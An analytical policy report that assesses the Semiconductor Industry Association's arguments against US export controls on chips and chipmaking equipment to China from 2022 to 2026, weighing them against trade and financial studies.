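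BIS also tried to prevent that by changing its definition of an advanced working-memory plant. The old definition was based on the spacing of features on a plant's chips, so a plant could avoid being classed as advanced while stacking chips to store more data in the same area. The new one used the size of each memory cell and the amount of data stored per square millimetre, and it covered plants that made HBM.

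### What SIA said about the package

The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA) issued a statement on the day of the October 2023 rules, but its *Latest News* page lists no press release on the December 2024 package. During the week of that package, SIA published news about global chip sales and several government grants.

SIA's quoted response came after four Chinese trade associations advised Chinese companies on 3 December to be wary of buying US chips. The associations covered industries such as telecommunications, cars and semiconductors, and had 6,400 member companies between them. The Financial Express' *US chips are ‘no longer safe’* (2024), a reprinted Reuters story, notes that they didn't explain why the chips were unsafe. The Internet Society of China encouraged companies to work with chip firms from other countries and to use chips made in China. The China Association of Communication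 Enterprises wanted the government to investigate the supply chain for critical infrastructure.

SIA called the appeals "unhelpful" and the claims about safety and reliability "simply inaccurate". It repeated that "export controls should be narrow and targeted to meet specific national security objectives" and encouraged both governments to avoid further escalation. In the quoted remarks, SIA didn't raise its usual objection to unilateral controls or comment on any particular part of the new rules.

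The associations' advice is some evidence for SIA's fear that controls drive customers away. But SIA had mostly described companies trying to avoid complicated US rules, while these customers would have been following political advice. It was also unclear how many companies would follow it. Tom Nunlist of the consultancy Trivium China told Reuters that companies could treat the warnings as soft advice and that what they did would depend on the market. He thought China's new ban on exporting some critical minerals to the United States mattered much more.

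SIA was more openly critical on 13 January 2025, when it joined SEMI, the National Foreign Trade Council (NFTC) and three other industry groups in a letter to President Biden (NFTC, *Export Controls Rulemaking*, 2025). The groups had heard that the government was about to tighten the HBM controls while companies were still commenting on the December rule. They asked Biden to stop issuing last-minute regulations without consultation, including rules on the worldwide sale of AI chips, and warned that US companies could lose their market leadership because of unilateral controls.

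The letter was mainly about procedure. It didn't discuss the HBM limits or propose a better control. BIS had argued in 2023 that advance notice would let Chinese buyers stockpile equipment, and the same risk applies to memory. But BIS had given companies until 31 December to comply with the HBM control it announced on 2 December, so it was evidently willing to accept a short delay.

The Bureau of Industry and Security amended the December rule in mid-January and extended the comment deadline to 14 March. SIA filed its comments on the December rule on 28 February and cited them in a footnote to its 14 March comments on the January changes.

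In the March comments, the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA) repeated its call for coordination with other supplier countries. It also asked the new Trump administration to evaluate whether past chip restrictions had achieved their aims, how far foreign companies had replaced US technology, and whether other policies might work better. SIA said that many customers were already moving to non-US suppliers but gave no figures, which such an evaluation could have supplied.

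The January rule also told chip manufacturers and packaging companies to presume that advanced processors were controlled AI chips, unless a company that met BIS's conditions vouched that they weren't. SIA wanted an exemption for chips with fewer than ten billion transistors, since BIS was worried about chips with more than 30 billion. It offered to limit the exemption to chips without HBM if BIS thought it too generous. This proposal was more useful than SIA's comments of January 2024, which proposed no new thresholds.

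### Foreign rivals and foreign direct product rules

SIA objects to US-only controls because foreign rivals can take the sales that US companies lose. Foreign direct product rules could stop those rivals, but SIA objects to these too, because they give foreign companies a reason to design US technology out of their products. If both objections were decisive, BIS could hardly restrict anything until US allies agreed.

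The Semiconductor Industry Association had made both objections in July 2020, in comments on a foreign direct product rule aimed at the Chinese telecoms company Huawei. It warned that Huawei would buy chips from other foreign companies, and that chip plants abroad would look for alternatives to US tools and software. SIA asked BIS to work with allies and, as a fallback if "extensive efforts" failed, to consider bringing the foreign-made items under US controls so that American suppliers of comparable goods wouldn't be at a disadvantage.

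By January 2024 the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA) was warning that foreign direct product rules made design-out, the replacement of US technology by foreign companies, worse. In November 2024, however, it relied on those rules to argue for looser controls on certain masks, which carry the patterns for advanced chips. BIS required a licence to send these masks to any country. SIA said BIS could safely drop the requirement for allies, partly because the foreign direct product rules would still apply if somebody sent the goods on to China.

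These positions are easier to reconcile if they apply to different periods. SIA wrote in 2020 that buyers would struggle to replace US tools in the short term but would have a reason to invest in alternatives. A foreign direct product rule could therefore block a rival's sales now and reduce demand for US technology later. The December 2024 rules are especially hard to escape quickly, because a foreign toolmaker would need even the chips in its tools to come from a plant without US equipment. The case for the rules depends heavily on how long it would take to replace US technology, which SIA has not estimated.

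Agreement among the allies would largely answer both objections. If Japan controlled the same tools for the same uses, its companies couldn't take the orders American companies lost, and a buyer would gain nothing by replacing an American part with a Japanese one. BIS would also have less need to apply US law to Japanese products. BIS took this approach in September 2024 with controls on several advanced technologies, allowing exports without individual licences to countries that had adopted comparable controls, and SIA commended it. SIA's preference hasn't changed since. In its comments on a new rule about affiliates of listed companies, its first recommendation was to avoid unilateral controls that put US industry at a disadvantage (Semiconductor Industry Association, 2025).

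The December exemptions fall short of such an agreement. BIS exempted Japan and the Netherlands partly because they had the authority to control tools, but they might not use it as widely as the United States does. Where they don't, their companies can still make sales that American companies can't. Buyers might also keep avoiding US parts if they expect the United States to act alone next time. Even a complete agreement among the allies would not bind China's own toolmakers, which were already growing.

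## Do broad, unilateral controls harm US industry?

SIA warns that controls shrink the market open to US chip companies, which earn most of their revenue abroad and spend a large part of it on research. It expects foreign rivals to take the lost sales, and customers elsewhere to become wary of US rules and buy fewer US parts, even parts that the rules don't cover. In China, SIA argues, local companies no longer face the strongest American competition, so they can earn money from products that are merely "good enough", improve them, and later sell them abroad. SIA argues that US companies would then have less to spend on research and China would depend on them less, so the controls would also fail on security grounds.

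### SIA's figures and two forecasts

In its January 2024 comments on the chip rule, the Semiconductor Industry Association again put the overseas share of US chip sales at more than 80%, and China's share at 35% in 2022. In March 2025 it put the overseas share at roughly 70% and said companies spent about 20% of their revenue on research and development. It didn't explain the lower overseas share, but American data centres may have been buying more chips.

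If research spending stays at 20% of sales, a company that loses $1 billion of Chinese sales would spend $200 million less on research. But a company can protect its research budget by cutting other costs or paying its shareholders less, so the size of this effect is uncertain. The Commerce Department acknowledged in a December 2023 assessment, which SIA quoted, that export controls "may reduce" the funds available for corporate research.

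SIA took the idea of a "virtuous innovation cycle", in which foreign sales pay for the research that wins more sales, from a Boston Consulting Group report. The report's title warned that restricting trade with China "could end US leadership" in semiconductors. It was published in March 2020, more than two years before the first October controls, so it is a forecast about possible restrictions, not evidence about the ones BIS later chose.

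A newer forecast has a similar limitation, because it assumes the loss of far more sales than the actual controls stop. In *Decoupling Risks*, written for the think tank ITIF, Long (2025) estimated that US firms would lose about $77 billion in the first year if all US chip sales to China suddenly ended. The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025) put the US share of the world market at 50.7%, or roughly $320 billion of 2024 sales, so Long's loss would be about a quarter of US revenue.

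Long estimates that South Korean firms would gain about $21 billion, European Union firms $15 billion, Taiwanese firms $14 billion and Japanese firms $12 billion, while mainland Chinese firms would gain only $9 billion. If the model is roughly right, most of the immediate damage would come from companies in friendly countries, and their governments could prevent much of it by adopting the same controls.

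### The case for accepting some lost sales

Supporters of the controls don't generally deny that US companies lose revenue. CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls* lists three aims behind the rules of 2022 to 2024: to cut China off from advanced AI chips, to stop it from buying or making alternatives, and to limit the cost to US industry by leaving less advanced products on sale. On this view, some lost sales are acceptable if the controls slow China's AI and military computing. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, said in November 2026 that the best American AI chips are "simply not for sale to our foremost enemy" (Select Committee on the CCP, *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting*, 2026).

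*Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), a study for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, cites one paper arguing that such restrictions can be the best choice for a dominant country even if they destroy some value for its own firms. It cites another whose model implies that comprehensive semiconductor restrictions could raise welfare at home. These theoretical results don't establish how much lost revenue BIS should accept, but they do mean that harm to US companies isn't enough to show that a control was a mistake.

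Supporters also argue that China was trying to replace American technology anyway. Its government had announced the Made in China 2025 programme and a national chip plan well before October 2022. CSIS's *Collateral Damage* describes the $47.5 billion chip fund that China announced in May 2024 as the third round of state-led investment in a decade. CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* points out that China came to dominate both silicon solar cells and the equipment for making them, though the United States never restricted that equipment. CSIS thinks chipmaking tools turned out differently because they are much harder to build.

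The third argument is that buyers can't quickly replace the best US products. Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary responsible for the 2023 and 2024 rules, agreed with SIA that foreign availability matters. "I have to make damn sure China can't just buy this stuff" from Japan, Korea or Europe, she said in December 2024. She and SIA disagreed mainly about whether BIS had made sure of that.

### Lost revenue and research budgets

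Crosignani and colleagues offer the most detailed evidence on the first step in SIA's argument. They recorded when BIS added Chinese organisations to its restricted lists, and used a commercial database of suppliers and customers to find the US companies that had been selling to them. They then compared those suppliers with US firms of similar size in the same industry that also exported to China but had no newly listed customer.

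In the weeks around a listing, the suppliers' shares fell 2.5% more than expected from market movements. That is an average loss of $857 million per company, or about $130 billion across the 156 suppliers in the sample. Their revenue fell 8.6% relative to the comparison firms, and their employment fell 6.6%. Over the next three years, they did not make up for the lost Chinese customers with new ones in the United States or allied countries.

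This is strong evidence that controls cost the affected companies money. It is weaker evidence about the October 2023 and December 2024 rules, because the share-price and company-accounts data end in 2022 and cover every industry. The study also examines listings of named customers, while the chip rules apply to products. The suppliers did not significantly cut capital spending, which Crosignani and colleagues take as a sign that the suppliers' long-term investment opportunities had not changed much. The main results don't cover research budgets, on which SIA's argument depends.

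In CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?*, Andreas Schumacher sorted the 30 companies in a leading US index of chip shares by what their managers had told investors about the controls. He then compared their research spending in the two years before and after each round of controls. After the October 2022 controls, research spending rose by 68% at the affected companies and 27% at the others.

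Most of the affected companies sold products for AI data centres, where demand was growing much faster than for other chips, so their results don't show that the controls helped. Schumacher gives this demand as one likely explanation for the results and mentions government subsidies as another. His comparison for 2019, when the United States restricted sales to Huawei, is less affected by the AI boom. Research spending then rose by about 30% in both groups, and patent filings rose by 21% at the affected companies and 12% at the rest. The comparison covers too few companies to rule out a modest effect, but a severe one should have been visible.

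*Export Restrictions and the Ripple Effect*, a research poster, offers contrary evidence. It estimates that US suppliers' shares fell by 2.93% after the government listed their Chinese customers, while Chinese suppliers' shares rose by 3.48%. It also finds that innovation and financial performance declined among the US suppliers. The share-price result is close to the New York Fed's, so the loss of value looks fairly well established, but the effect on research is still in dispute.

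SIA announced in February 2026 that worldwide chip sales had risen 25.6%, from $630.5 billion in 2024 to a record $791.7 billion in 2025. This growth doesn't settle whether the controls harm US industry, because the figures cover every chip company in the world and every kind of chip. More importantly, they don't show what US companies would have sold without the controls.

Suppose an American company's AI chip sales rise from $10 billion to $30 billion in the years after it loses the Chinese market. The controls may still have cost it $5 billion if it could have made more chips and sold them in China. But if its suppliers were already working at full capacity, the controls cost it almost nothing, because other customers bought every chip that China didn't. The sales figures are the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires knowing how much spare capacity the company had and what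 other buyers were willing to pay.

In May 2025, SIA asked the government to judge any policy by its effect on the US share of the world chip market. This measure has the same problem, because booming AI sales outside China can raise the US share while some SIA members lose most of their business in China.

### Who takes the lost sales

SIA's argument depends on rivals taking the sales that US companies lose. *Throwing sand in the chips* (Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino, 2026), a study for the European Commission's research centre, tested this with monthly trade figures from January 2017 to August 2024. It followed 32 product categories, including chips and chipmaking equipment, through four rounds of US controls between 2020 and 2023, and compared trade in the controlled products with trade in other products and with other destinations.

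US chip exports to China fell by 21%. Chip exports from the other countries in the study rose at first, but the effect turned negative after about eight months and was not significant on average. Foreign chipmakers therefore don't seem to have replaced the lost American sales for long, at least not from factories outside China. Foreign direct product rules may have helped prevent them from doing so.

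By contrast, other countries' equipment exports to China rose by 66.2%, or about $11.45 billion a year, compared with the average before the controls. The increase was 139% for the European Union and 65% for Japan. This supports SIA's complaint about the US-only equipment controls.

But Bonnet and colleagues found no significant fall in US equipment exports. Foreign toolmakers may have won new orders without taking many existing ones from Americans, and some Chinese buyers were probably stocking up before the rules tightened. Trade figures also record where a machine was shipped from, regardless of who owns the factory. CSIS reports that US toolmakers had greatly expanded production abroad to keep supplying China. Singapore was among the places whose equipment exports rose, and some of those machines may have been made by American companies.

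The chip figure of 21% probably also leaves out part of what US chip designers lost, because Taiwanese factories make many of their chips, and these can reach China without passing through the United States. Taiwan was the only other exporter in the study whose sales of both chips and equipment to China fell. Bonnet and colleagues attribute this to its close ties with the US industry.

All of these figures stop before the December 2024 rules, which BIS wrote partly in response to such equipment sales.

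### Wary customers

Design-out is the hardest of SIA's claims to test, because a customer who chooses a Japanese component leaves no record of having avoided an American one. By January 2024 SIA was saying that design-out was already under way, even among customers the rules didn't affect. It compared the risk to what happened to the US satellite and machine tool industries under earlier controls, but gave no figures for either industry.

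Crosignani and colleagues found that after BIS listed a US supplier's Chinese customer, the supplier also became more likely to lose other Chinese customers that weren't on any list. The number of such relationships that ended rose by 50% to 75%, and the number of new Chinese customers fell by 60% to 68%. Crosignani and colleagues think the suppliers feared that unlisted customers would pass goods on to listed firms or be listed themselves.

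On that reading, the American company was the one being cautious. The database records when a relationship began and ended but not who ended it, so some of the customers may have left for the reasons SIA describes. Either way, the controls reduced trade that they didn't prohibit. But this result is about Chinese customers, and SIA's larger claim is that buyers in Europe, Japan and elsewhere will turn away from US technology. The same study found no significant change in the suppliers' share of customers in Europe or in allied Asian countries over three years, which is some evidence against that claim, at least for the listings up to 2022.

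### Chinese suppliers and "good enough" products

Chinese equipment makers won 47.25% of the machinery tenders of Chinese chip plants between January and August 2023, according to a market analysis that SIA cited from a Reuters report. SIA attributed this to the controls, arguing that US companies could no longer service their machines in China and that even plants making older chips were replacing US machines with local ones.

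The number shows that Chinese toolmakers were winning a lot of business, but not how much of it the controls caused, because SIA gave no figure for the years before October 2022. The controls made little difference if local firms had already been winning 45% of tenders, whereas a starting share of 25% would mean a large change. A count of tenders also gives a simple cleaning machine the same weight as a far more complex one. US companies could still service plants that made only older chips, so SIA's explanation applies mainly to plants whose status was unclear.

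There is better evidence that restrictions push Chinese buyers towards local suppliers. Crosignani and colleagues found that Chinese firms listed by BIS lost American suppliers and gained Chinese ones, compared with similar unlisted firms. The listed firms ended up with about as many suppliers as before. China's industrial policy alone can't easily explain this shift, since it applied to both groups.

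Chinese firms added to the Entity List replaced the suppliers they lost, but the replacements may not have been as good. Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa (2026) found that being listed caused significant declines in these firms' revenue, employment and assets. That is roughly what a supporter of the controls would hope for in the short run, but it doesn't settle SIA's longer-term worry that the new suppliers will improve with practice.

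SIA also argued that broader controls make it easier for would-be Chinese competitors to justify investing. If a control covers only the most advanced products, a competitor must make an enormous investment to serve a fairly small market. Covering older and cheaper products as well makes the protected market much larger. The Biden administration evidently accepted some of this argument, since it continued to allow sales of less advanced products.

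The argument applies better to tools and ordinary chips than to AI processors. The market for the most advanced AI chips is already huge, with up to 100,000 of them in a single data centre, so even a narrow control gives Huawei a good reason to build its own, whether or not it can. CSIS reported in December 2024 that Huawei was buying high-bandwidth memory from foreign firms, mostly Samsung, and that its Chinese manufacturer, SMIC, was making advanced chips by using older lithography machines repeatedly on the same layer. SIA had cited SMIC's chip for a new Huawei phone as evidence that China was progressing despite the controls, but that progress relied on a good deal of foreign equipment.

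### The same warning in 2025, and the rules of 2026

SIA repeated its argument in January 2025, when BIS issued the AI diffusion rule. The rule divided the world into three tiers. Eighteen low-risk destinations had easy access to AI chips, while China and other embargoed countries had almost none. Each country in between had a quota of 790 million units of total processing performance, enough for about 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. In *SIA Statement on Biden Administration Action Imposing New Export Controls* (2025), SIA's chief executive, John Neuffer, said he was "deeply disappointed" and warned of "ceding strategic markets to our competitors".

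The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA) added in April that the quotas would push customers towards other suppliers, even ones with less advanced technology. It pointed out that India and Luxembourg had the same quota, and cited the overseas expansion of Alibaba's and Huawei's cloud businesses. The case for harm was stronger for the quotas than for the China rules, because these buyers were not the target and there was no security reason to deny them access. But SIA also asked that any control reflect "a verifiable assessment" of whether comparable foreign products existed in sufficient quantity, and it offered no such assessment of Huawei's chips.

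BIS announced in May 2025 that it would withdraw the rule, and formally withdrew it in November 2026. It had never enforced the quotas, so nobody can measure what effect they would have had.

The affiliates rule of September 2025 extended the restrictions on listed organisations to any foreign company they own at least half of. The Semiconductor Industry Association estimated in October that this would add thousands of companies, possibly tens of thousands, to the about 3,000 on the Entity List and the thousands on other lists. Many of the added companies would be buying ordinary goods that foreign suppliers also sell. SIA wanted BIS to restrict affiliates only if their listed owners had diverted goods to them or were likely to.

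Foreign availability is a serious objection here, because a buyer can replace a common component much more easily than an H100. But the rule did address a real weakness. Industry sources had told CSIS that SMIC, Huawei and others were getting US equipment through shell companies and partner firms, and BIS can't list new subsidiaries as fast as companies create them. SIA's test would have required BIS to find the evidence first.

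SIA had asked for at least 60 more days to prepare. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) suspended the rule for a year from November 2025, and its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) extended the suspension to 10 January 2027.

Controls on AI chips tightened in other ways, including the 2025 licence requirement for Nvidia's H20. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the November rule that ended the diffusion framework, requires a licence to supply advanced chips to overseas data centres that provide significant computing power to Chinese companies. It also requires a licence for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because the Bureau thinks chips are especially likely to be diverted from those countries.

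Companies with US headquarters are exempt from the five-country requirement if the exporter meets reporting conditions. American cloud companies can therefore keep building in Malaysia with fewer obstacles than a Malaysian competitor, which protects some US sales but gives local buyers a reason to look for other suppliers. BIS also said it would consider import restrictions and other penalties for countries that tolerate evasion. Such penalties are very different from the coordination with other governments that SIA has asked for since 2022.

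BIS again put the rule into force first, then accepted comments for 60 days. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, describes some of the changes as generally expected and others as not. For almost four years, SIA had been asking BIS to propose major rules before putting them into force.
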